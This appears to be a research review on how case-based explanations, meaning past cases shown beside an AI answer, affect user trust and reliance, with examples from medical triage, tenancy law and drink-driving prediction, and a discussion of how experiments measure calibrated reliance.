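# Case-based explanations and user trust in AI answers: evidence from medical triage and legal question answering

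## What a case-based explanation is and why it might change trust

A case-based explanation is one or more past cases with known outcomes that an AI system shows beside its answer, either to justify the answer or to help the user check it. The past case may be an earlier patient with similar symptoms, a photograph of a similar skin mark or, in law, a precedent, meaning an earlier court decision that guides or binds later ones. Some researchers call this example-based explanation. The idea is older than large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but many people now ask these models medical and legal questions, and they have little basis for judging an answer shown on its own.

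In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her jaw has ached since the morning and that she feels sick, and asks whether she needs to see anyone. This is a question of triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. The chatbot answers that a routine appointment will do. Below the answer, it shows the record of an earlier patient, a 49-year-old man whose same symptoms came from recent dental work and the painkillers he took for it. The woman must now decide whether to wait for an appointment or go to hospital.

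In the legal example, a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the whole deposit because of marks on a wall. The model answers no and cites a precedent in which a court ordered a landlord to repay a deposit after similar damage. The tenant must then decide whether to press the claim, settle, or pay for a lawyer. Neither the tenant nor the user in the medical example can easily tell whether the model's answer is right. Both can compare their own situation with the past case, but what they learn from the comparison depends on how the model came to present that case.

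### From case store to screen

The system needs a store of cases. In *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025) say that each case holds a description of the problem, the solution someone applied, and the outcome. The outcome matters a good deal in triage, because a record that ends with a nurse's advice to stay at home shows only what the nurse thought. A reader can also learn whether the advice was sound if the record follows the patient for another week.

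The system next needs a similarity measure, a rule for scoring how alike two cases are. For a table of facts such as age and blood pressure, the rule can add up the differences column by column. For text, a program usually turns each description into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, an early overview of the field, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) described a physician who sees a new patient and remembers one from two weeks before. They noted that the memory helps if important symptoms prompted it, and not the patient's hair colour. A computer's measure can also match cases on irrelevant features. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) points out that language models encode similarity partly through grammar and context of use, so two patients' descriptions may score as close partly because they are phrased alike.

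A good measure of similarity between cases can make examples much more useful. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained an image model both to classify images and to match human judgments of similarity. They used it to choose examples for laypeople looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The laypeople reached 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with examples from a model trained only to classify.

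Using the store and the similarity measure, the system retrieves the past cases most similar to the new problem and displays one or more of them with the model's answer. The model may produce that answer before or after retrieval, and the order affects what the user can learn from a past case.

Case-based explanations come from case-based reasoning, which Aamodt and Plaza describe as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution for the new problem, revises that solution if a test shows it to be faulty, and retains whatever may help with later problems. The past case is therefore the source of the answer. A language model can work in a similar order if a search program first adds past cases to the model's input. In *Case-Based Reasoning and Large Language Model Synergies*, the organisers of the CBR-LLM workshop expect such combinations to reduce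 hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Still, the presence of a case in the model's input does not prove that the answer depended on it.

Other systems produce the answer first and then look for a case to go with it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with skin images in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Their model made its prediction, and the system then generated explanations from the model's output. Liu and colleagues see a particular danger when one model gives the answer and a different model picks the supporting example. The example "becomes persuasion rather than justification", they write, if it looks convincing to people but has no connection with how the first model reached its answer.

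Whether the system retrieved the case before or after the model answered affects what the woman with the aching jaw can conclude. If the model based its answer on the dental patient's record, she has found the flaw in the answer when she notices that she has had no dental work. If the system fetched the record afterwards, she learns only that this patient's case doesn't support the answer for her, and the answer may rest on something better. Either way, a past case with a verified outcome is still some evidence about what an aching jaw and nausea can mean.

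### Which past case the user sees

Designers also have to choose which cases the search may return, and there are three common designs:

- **Same-answer retrieval** searches only among cases whose label, meaning the recorded correct answer, matches the model's answer. Xu and colleagues used this design, showing similar images "with the same label as the prediction". They also cite a survey in which retrieval of similar images was one of the two most common explanation techniques in dermatology.
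- **Open retrieval** returns the most similar cases whatever their label. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used this design, showing the two nearest examples from the model's training data.
- **Nearest case for each possible answer** puts the best match for every option on the screen. Liu and colleagues call this neutral decision support, and in their version the user does not see the model's own answer.

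To see why the choice matters, suppose the store holds records of three patients with an aching jaw and nausea. The closest match to the woman of 58 is a woman of 61 who needed emergency care for a heart attack. The next closest, a woman of 55, also needed emergency care. The third, the man of 49 with the dental work, needed only a routine appointment. Suppose also that the woman of 58 is having a heart attack, so "routine appointment" is the wrong answer.

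| Design | Shown if the model answers "routine appointment" (wrong) | Shown if the model answers "emergency care" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer retrieval | Man of 49, routine | Woman of 61, emergency |
| Open retrieval (one case) | Woman of 61, emergency | Woman of 61, emergency |
| Nearest case for each answer | Woman of 61, emergency, and man of 49, routine | Woman of 61, emergency, and man of 49, routine |

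Under same-answer retrieval, the past case's outcome matches the model's answer whether the model is right or wrong, so the user cannot use it to detect an error. The user can only notice that the past case is a poor match for the current one, which Chen and colleagues note is how people caught errors in some earlier studies. But the woman would have to know that the dental work matters, and a large store may well contain a patient who looks more similar and needed only a routine appointment. Under open retrieval, the user can see the conflict, because the model recommends a routine appointment and the most similar patient needed an ambulance.

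Chen and colleagues' counts show that open retrieval does not always warn users. Their 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which profession a short biography described. The screen showed the true label and the model's prediction for each of the two examples, so participants could see whether the model had erred on similar cases. That record is informative in principle, because a model that tended to answer similar past questions correctly is more likely to be correct now. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same reasoning for language models.

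In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model's current prediction was wrong in 78 of the decisions that participants made with examples. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong on both examples. This never happened in the 130 decisions where the current prediction was right, so errors on both examples reliably indicated that the current prediction was wrong too. In 33 of the 78, however, the model had been right on both examples, so its record gave participants no reason to doubt it. Past cases could also mislead participants about the correct answer. Someone who simply copied the true label of the nearest example would have been right 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions, so it is sometimes right to ignore a past case that contradicts the model.

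When a system shows the nearest case for each possible answer, the user always sees a case against the model's answer, so the presence of a contrary case isn't evidence that the model is wrong. The user has to judge which case is closer. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* describes a system for text that helps by giving the distance to each supporting and contradicting case. In one of its examples, nothing in the data resembled the new text, so it made sense for the user to ask an expert. Aamodt and Plaza mention early legal programs that took a similar two-sided approach, using precedents to build arguments for both parties. A designer can also make a two-sided display misleading by choosing a weak contrary case. Liu and colleagues tested a display that paired the nearest example for the predicted answer with the furthest example for the alternative. They used it only to evaluate their method,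 and warned that in practice it would probably lead people to follow the model too readily.

### Trust and reliance

Most of these studies measure trust as a user's stated willingness to depend on a system, usually given as a rating. Reliance is whether the user's final decision follows the model's answer. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, the woman with the aching jaw might give the chatbot a low rating and still stay at home because the hospital is far away. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) defines trust somewhat differently, as belief that the information is credible and correct, and separates it from finding the answer useful. In its experiment, users' trust in answers that a model composed from retrieved documents did not always match the quality of those answers.

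Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, by an amount that fits the model's accuracy. For example, a user who accepts nine in ten of a model's answers, whether they are right or wrong, relies on it heavily but cannot tell its errors from its right answers. Another user who accepts eight in ten right answers and three in ten wrong ones relies on the model less, usually with better results. A past case that only makes people accept more answers, right and wrong alike, would raise trust without improving its calibration.

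The public already trusts language models to a fair degree on health and legal matters. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. On health issues, 66.9% trusted information from these models at least somewhat, including 18.0% who trusted it very much. The figures for legal matters were 69.0% and 18.7%. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than language models, and newspapers, television and social media less.

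These percentages are probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel of volunteers, and 92.7% of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users were much more willing to trust the models, with odds 3.6 times those of other respondents on health and 4.5 times on law. The survey also measured trust in general, so it cannot show whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones.

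### Checking or persuasion

Research on case-based explanations contains two competing expectations about how past cases affect users. The hopeful one is that a past case gives the user something to check. A layperson who cannot follow a model's calculations can still compare two patients or two tenancies, and can reject the answer if the comparison fails. Pradeep and colleagues express the usual version of this hope when they write of "transparent, example-driven justifications that build user trust". The rival expectation is that a real patient or a real judgment looks like proof, so few users examine it closely and they become readier to accept the answer whether or not it is correct. Both expectations are compatible with higher trust, so an experiment that measures only trust cannot show which one is right.

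Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how opposing explanations affect whether people accept a model's answers, using written arguments instead of past cases. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards, raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. When participants saw arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment.

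Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their results are slightly more favourable than that, since the gap between right and wrong answers grew from about 6 points to 16 with the one-sided argument, and to about 21 with the two-sided one. The samples were also small. Each condition had 25 participants who saw four wrong answers each, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgments in a hundred. The result makes it plausible that same-answer retrieval, which is similarly one-sided, would push people towards acceptance, but does not establish it, because a past case with a real outcome is a different kind of evidence from an argument that a model can write for any answer.

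An aid may also help and mislead the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report that physicians made more correct decisions overall with a model but also relied on it when they should not have.

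## How studies test whether trust follows accuracy

An experiment has to count how often users accept right and wrong answers separately to show whether past cases improve calibration or only raise acceptance. Suppose users read 100 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, and decide whether each patient needs emergency care or a routine appointment. A model also answers each vignette and is right on 80. One group of users sees only the model's answers, and the other also sees a past case with each answer. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer always chooses the right one.

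| | Answer alone | Answer with past case |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers accepted | 70 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Discrimination | 25 points | 10 points |

Discrimination is the share of right answers that users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A researcher who measured only acceptance would report that past cases raised it from 70% to 88%, and one who measured only final decisions would report that accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. Both reports would be true, but neither would show that users with past cases are much worse at telling the model's errors from its right answers. These users would have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every answer.

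Accuracy rose because this model is right so often that it pays to accept more of its answers, even indiscriminately. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what accuracy to expect from users who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If such users accept a share A of the answers, and the model is right with probability p, then:

expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

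With p at 80%, the formula gives 62% when users accept 70% of answers and 72.8% when they accept 88%. The higher acceptance rate alone would therefore have added 10.8 points. But users without cases scored 8 points above the formula's result, while users with cases scored only 3.2 points above it. Users with cases were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which reduced the gain by 4.8 points to 6.

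The gain becomes a loss if the model is right only half the time and users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy is 62.5% without cases (the average of 75% and 50%) and 55% with them (the average of 90% and 20%). When p is one half, the formula gives 50% at every level of acceptance, so accepting more answers can't make up for poorer discrimination. At these rates, past cases improve decisions only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Real users might change their behaviour with a worse model.

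The same difficulty affects published results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that many experiments in which explanations improved performance used a model more accurate than the participants. The explanations may have helped only by encouraging blind trust in the model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

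### Ratings and confidence

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge, with a model's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them also saw highlights on the words in each review that most influenced the model. Afterwards, participants rated four statements, such as that the AI was trustworthy, on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without. But when participants started with a wrong answer and the model was right, those who saw highlights switched to the right answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference that ratings alone would not have shown.

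People's ratings partly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with the tendency to follow its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People tended to report higher reliance when they made more use of the AI's explanations, and lower reliance when they made more use of the underlying evidence. A past case can serve as an explanation or as evidence, so a low trust rating from users who studied the cases need not mean that the cases failed.

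A single rating at the end of an experiment covers the whole system, and researchers cannot divide it between right and wrong answers. The alternative is to ask about each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right after reading its explanation. They compared these estimates with the model's actual accuracy in two ways:

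- **Expected calibration error** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the estimates into bands, find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If users are about 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% are right, that band has a gap of 30 points.
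- **Area under the curve (AUC)** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A user can do well on calibration error and badly on AUC. If a model is right 80% of the time, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has no calibration error, but those estimates do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

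Steyvers and colleagues used AUC to measure how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare answer with a statement of how sure the model was. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment clearly shows that extra material can raise trust in right and wrong answers alike.

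People who are better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones do not necessarily make better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the wording of an explanation happened to match the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in these trials, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A person who doubts one of four options still has to choose among the other three. The same problem arises with triage scales that have several levels of urgency, but not in the two-option vignettes.

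### The user's own first answer

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and catalogued how they measured behaviour. Two of the measures are calculated without regard to whether the model was right. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the model's, and the switch fraction is the share in which the user changes an earlier answer after seeing the advice.

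Researchers can also measure over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that users accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. In the vignette example, showing past cases raises over-reliance from 50% to 80% and lowers under-reliance from 25% to 10%. Discrimination equals 100% minus both rates.

These rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. If the woman with the aching jaw had already settled on a routine appointment, the model's wrong answer merely agreed with her, but she still counts as over-relying. To separate agreement from influence, Schemmer and colleagues used a human-first design, in which the user answers, sees the model's advice and then answers again. They set aside every decision in which the user's first answer matched the model's, and calculated two shares from the rest:

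- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of all cases in which the user was initially wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the user keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which the user was initially right and the model was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for a user who always recognised the better answer. The increase in switching in the hotel-review experiment was a rise in relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore conclude that participants did more than accept the advice more often.

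Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) used these measures to test example-based explanations in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants named the bird species in 12 photographs, before and after seeing a model's suggestion. One group also saw the two most similar photographs from the model's training data, without species labels. Relative AI reliance was 49.0% in this group and 41.1% among people who saw only the suggestion, while relative self-reliance was 79.3% with examples and 88.8% without. People who saw examples accepted more corrections but gave up more of their own right answers. Individual scores varied widely, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

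The result also depends on how researchers average the scores. Schemmer and colleagues pool everyone's decisions, which gives people who often start wrong more weight in relative AI reliance. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with one person who never switches and another who always does. If each has one relevant decision, the pooled figure is 50%, but if the person who always switches has two, it rises to 67%. Casolin and colleagues instead score each person separately and average the scores. They assign 50% to anyone with no relevant decisions, which can affect the results when each participant sees only five wrong suggestions.

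Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a human-first design and four showed the model's advice from the start (called AI-first here); some did both. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer AI-first designs because many real decisions involve no independent first answer and people may cling to their first guess. Their objection to human-first designs applies strongly to chatbots. A tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit often has no answer in mind, and might follow the model more readily than a participant who has just committed to an answer.

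### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons why people using a model do worse than they could. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

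Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with the model on ten two-option vignettes. The model is right on six and the person on four, and the vignettes contain enough detail to tell which answer is right. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on those six, keep their own answer on the other four, and get all ten right.

Ana follows the model nine times, including all six times it is right, and gets seven right. Nobody who followed the model nine times could do better, so her three errors come entirely from relying on it too much. Ben follows the model six times, which is the ideal number, but it is right only four of those times. He gets six right, and all four of his errors come from failing to tell good advice from bad.

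To measure the two kinds of loss, Guo and colleagues use four scores. R is the ideal decision-maker's score, here 10. R₀ is the better score from always following the model or always ignoring it, here 6. B is the person's actual score, and Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as that person does. The losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

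Ana has a reliance loss of 3/4 and no discrimination loss. Ben has no reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 1, meaning he did no better than if he had always followed the model. In real data, the ideal score is harder to determine because some errors can't be detected from the available information. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate of the ideal score that was too high, then confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative one.

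Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they led people to rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If past cases produced the same pattern, telling users to be more sceptical in general would help little, and users would need cases that helped them recognise particular errors.

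Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the model's prediction immediately. Asking participants to predict first may therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

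### Choosing errors, tasks and groups

Researchers often include more model errors than people would meet in ordinary use. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, so a random set of 16 reviews would have contained only about two errors. They selected 16 reviews so that the model was wrong on eight. When a model choosing between two options is right half the time, accepting more of its answers does not by itself make people more accurate, so their accuracy better reflects how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

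When a study includes many wrong answers, participants who notice them may become warier than ordinary users. In the study by Casolin and colleagues, the model was wrong on five of the 12 birds. The researchers told participants that it performed about as well as an average person and withheld participants' scores until the end. In an experiment on past cases, researchers should also show the cases the system would actually retrieve for each wrong answer. Under same-answer retrieval, some of these cases will look convincing, and picking obviously poor matches instead would make the errors too easy to catch.

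The result can also depend on how difficult the task is. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations did not reduce over-reliance when the mazes were easy, but did when the mazes were hard and checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. By the same reasoning, a past case may help little if comparing two patients takes as much effort as judging the new one directly.

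In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Casolin and colleagues chose this design so that preferring one style of explanation would not affect how people used another. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions. Steyvers and colleagues did this with nine styles of explanation, showing different people the same question in different styles. This design needs fewer participants because each person provides their own comparison. But someone who has learned from a past case that an aching jaw can signal a heart attack will remember it on the next vignette, even if that vignette comes without a case.

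Most of this research concerns answers that people can either accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no single right answer to score it against. The existing measures work fairly well for a triage level, but they are harder to apply to a paragraph of legal advice, which may state the law correctly and still give the wrong deadline.

### Control conditions

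Besides a well-chosen measure, a study needs comparison conditions to show the effect of past cases. Four conditions allow the main comparisons: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with relevant cases, and the answer with irrelevant cases.

| Comparison | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Answer alone against no AI | The model's answer helps or harms decisions |
| Answer with relevant cases against no AI | The complete system helps or harms decisions |
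| Answer with relevant cases against answer alone | Adding cases changes trust or decisions |
| Answer with relevant cases against answer with irrelevant cases | The content of the cases matters, beyond their presence |

The group without AI shows how well people do on their own. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite experiments in which people and models were about equally accurate, but people who saw the model's answers did worse on the questions it got wrong than they would have done unaided. Comparing two groups that both saw the model's answers would not have revealed that harm.

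A study needs an answer-alone group to show what the cases themselves contribute. In the bird experiment, people who saw only the model's suggestion improved on their first answers by 7.2 points, and people who also saw examples improved by 7.3 points. Without the answer-alone group, the 7.3-point gain might have looked like a benefit of the examples.

Showing people irrelevant cases tests whether they respond to what a case contains or just to seeing one. In a similar test, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Lai and Tan used fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw the model's answer with a heatmap that highlighted random words in the review. They accepted the model's answers more often than people who saw the answer alone, but less often than people who saw examples or a genuine heatmap. Some of an explanation's effect may come from its mere presence. Researchers have since tested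 the same possibility by putting random citations beside chatbot answers.

A suitable irrelevant case is hard to choose. If the woman with the aching jaw saw the record of a patient with a broken toe, she might conclude that the system was faulty and trust it less than if she had seen no case. The comparison would then exaggerate the value of relevant cases. The record of a patient with jaw pain from a sports injury would be a fairer control, since it would look plausible but tell her little about her own condition.

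A past case can also teach people about the problem without affecting their trust in the model. Lai and Tan included a group who saw examples but no answer from the model, which makes it possible to measure this effect separately. If people who saw only examples decided as well as people who also saw the model's answer, the second group's improvement would not be evidence that they had learned when to trust the model.

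## Blood-alcohol predictions explained by one past case

In 2003 Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey built a case-based system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using details such as how long the person had spent in the pub and how much they had drunk. They asked 37 people how convincing its predictions were with no explanation, with a past case, or with a rule. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (2021), believe this was the first experiment on how people respond to past cases as explanations. Participants found the cases significantly more convincing than the rules, a result that Gates, Leake and Wilkerson describe as decisive in *Cases are King* (2023).

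Suppose the system predicts that a man who drank five pints in three hours is over the limit. It could explain this with a rule that anyone who drinks more than four pints in under four hours is over, but the reader would have to trust that the threshold is right. It could instead describe a man of similar build who drank the same amount in the same time and failed a breath test. Most adults can compare two evenings of drinking without help, which may be partly why cases did so well, but fewer could compare two people's jaw pain or two tenancy disputes.

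Convincingness here means how far an explanation persuades the user that the system's decision was correct. This is close to trust in a single answer, and an average rating of either doesn't measure whether users can tell when the system is wrong. The 2003 result therefore shows only that cases persuaded people better than rules did.

There is some evidence that cases can make errors look better. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with a total of 349 people, on a neural network that classified images. When people saw past cases alongside the network's answers, they judged its misclassifications to be more correct. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives an example of how this could happen. A network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the most similar images in its training data look like 6s but are labelled 0. Someone who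 sees those images understands the mistake and may come to see it as reasonable.

For years, hardly anyone tested such effects. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results on systems that use a store of cases to explain a neural network, and read 90 papers in full. Fewer than five had adequately tested on users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

Researchers also had to decide which case to show. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a friend trying to persuade you not to drive, and argue that the friend needs a similar but more marginal case. The man with five pints would learn more from someone like him who was over the limit after four, because an extra pint can only raise the blood-alcohol level. This is a good reason to be convinced, provided the system hasn't left out a similar man who drank six and was under the limit. However, Gates and colleagues report that participants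 did not favour marginal cases for blood alcohol in a study that also covered hospital decisions about bronchiolitis.

### Four displays of the same prediction

Gates and colleagues returned to the drink-driving task with 85 records of people leaving a pub. Each record gave the person's gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal and length of stay, and whether the person was over the limit. The system made each prediction by finding the most similar record and using its outcome.

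The nearest case therefore always agreed with the prediction. As with same-answer retrieval, a participant who saw just that case could detect an error only by noticing that the case was a poor match. The system weighted all five features equally, so it could treat two people as similar even if one had drunk much more than the other.

The researchers recruited 110 people and analysed the 89 who correctly completed all 12 trials. In each trial, participants entered the details of a pub visit, either in a form or by answering the system's questions, and then saw a prediction with one of four displays:

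- the nearest case alone;
- the nearest case with a table of its similarities to and differences from the current one;
- the nearest case with a similar comparison in sentences;
- the nearest case over the limit and the nearest case under it.

Each participant saw each display three times. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants which ones. After each prediction, participants answered three questions on a five-point scale: whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision-making (goodness), whether it was convincing, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions (trust).

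The display with two opposing cases received the lowest ratings. The table below shows how much higher the other displays scored, adjusted for how similar the nearest case was and whether the prediction was wrong. Each figure is the midpoint of the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Advantage over the display with two opposing cases | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47) | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.49) |
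| Nearest case with table | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.60) | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.61) | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.52) |
| Nearest case with sentences | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.48) |

These differences are modest on a five-point scale, and several of the intervals come close to zero. Without adjusting for similarity and wrongness, the nearest case alone still scored significantly higher on convincingness and trust, but not on goodness. About half of the participants gave the nearest case alone a higher average trust rating than the two opposing cases. Just over a fifth rated the two opposing cases higher, and the rest rated the two displays equally.

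The three displays without an opposing case did not differ significantly from one another. Having participants fill in a form rather than answer questions that led the system to its match also made no measurable difference. Gates and colleagues infer that the case itself provides most of the explanation for a decision, and the paper's title puts this more strongly. But every participant saw a case in every trial, so the experiment cannot show that cases raise trust. The 2003 experiment was better designed to test this because it included a no-explanation condition.

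About 90% of the participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 37% said they could write AI code. They may have been more comfortable than most people with a table of features, and Gates and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to others.

### Whether ratings followed accuracy

Participants rated each prediction separately, so the researchers could compare ratings of right and wrong predictions. Whether a prediction was wrong had a significant effect on trust (F = 10.5, p = 0.001) and a larger one on convincingness (F = 20.0, p < 0.001). F compares the variation in ratings associated with a factor to the unexplained variation. The similarity of the nearest case also affected trust (F = 8.2, p = 0.004) and convincingness (F = 9.6, p = 0.002), but had no significant effect on goodness.

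An F value does not show the direction of an effect or its size in rating points. Gates and colleagues say only that the results appear to suggest lower ratings for wrong predictions and for poor matches, and they leave confirmation to further study. If they are right about the direction, participants could sometimes detect errors without feedback. Because the analysis also included similarity, participants were probably using more than the system's measure of how well the cases matched. Many would have known from experience that how much someone drinks matters more than their frame size.

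Even so, this is weak evidence of calibrated trust. All participants saw the same 12 pub visits in the same order, and only about six came with wrong predictions, so one or two unusual records could account for part of the effect. The ratings were also generous overall. The average trust rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for all four displays, although the system got about half of the answers wrong on a question with two options, roughly the same as random guessing. The researchers had chosen the 12 visits to include many errors, so the system may do better on the full set of records.

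Trust in this system was arguably too high, so showing two opposing cases, which lowered the ratings, may have brought trust closer to a justified level, even though Gates and colleagues call the opposing case "detrimental" to trust. Whether this was an improvement depends on which predictions people trusted less. Suppose the opposing case lowered average trust by 0.3 points and half of the predictions were wrong. If trust fell by 0.6 points for the wrong predictions and not at all for the right ones, that would be a clear improvement. If it fell by 0.3 points for both, people became more sceptical without getting any better at finding errors. Gates and colleagues report only the average fall across right and wrong predictions, so either is possible.

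### Why people might dislike the more useful display

Gates and colleagues had expected the opposing case to help. It shows users roughly where the boundary between "over" and "under" lies, so they can judge which side the current drinker is on. If the man who drank five pints sees that one person much like him was over the limit and another equally like him was under it, he learns that the prediction is a close call, which he couldn't tell from the nearest case alone.

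The display with two opposing cases included the nearest case, so it contained everything in the simplest display and more. Yet on the adjusted figures participants rated it lower even for goodness, the question about information for assessing the system's decisions. People may give higher ratings to explanations that are easy to follow and point to one answer. Two cases with opposite outcomes take longer to compare and may not point to either answer. Participants may also have found the layout confusing, and the ratings don't show whether either reason is right.

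A small earlier study, *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005), points towards the first. It tested a system that showed the retrieved case, a short text about how that case differed from the current one, and a measure of the system's confidence. When confidence was low, the system also showed a counter-case. In this preliminary evaluation, which had 12 participants according to Gates and Leake, caveats appeared to reduce users' confidence. Nugent and colleagues present this as a drawback. But if the system was wrong more often when it was unsure, users should have been less confident then. A designer who chose displays by their ratings would remove the caveats.

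Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that designers should generally avoid case-based explanations, partly because users dislike them. In an experiment by Dodge and colleagues on predictions of reoffending, the case-based explanation gave the number of past defendants who matched the current one on the recorded features, and the share of them who had reoffended. Participants judged this the least fair of four explanation styles. One objected that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the matching people had the outcome the model predicted.

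These were ratings of fairness, and a count of 22 defendants differs from one past case. Still, the participant's objection was sensible, and the evidence for it came from the explanation. Dodge's better argument is that most models do not produce answers by looking up the nearest cases, so those cases cannot explain how such a model reached its answer. That objection does not apply to the drink-driving system, which took its answer from the nearest case.

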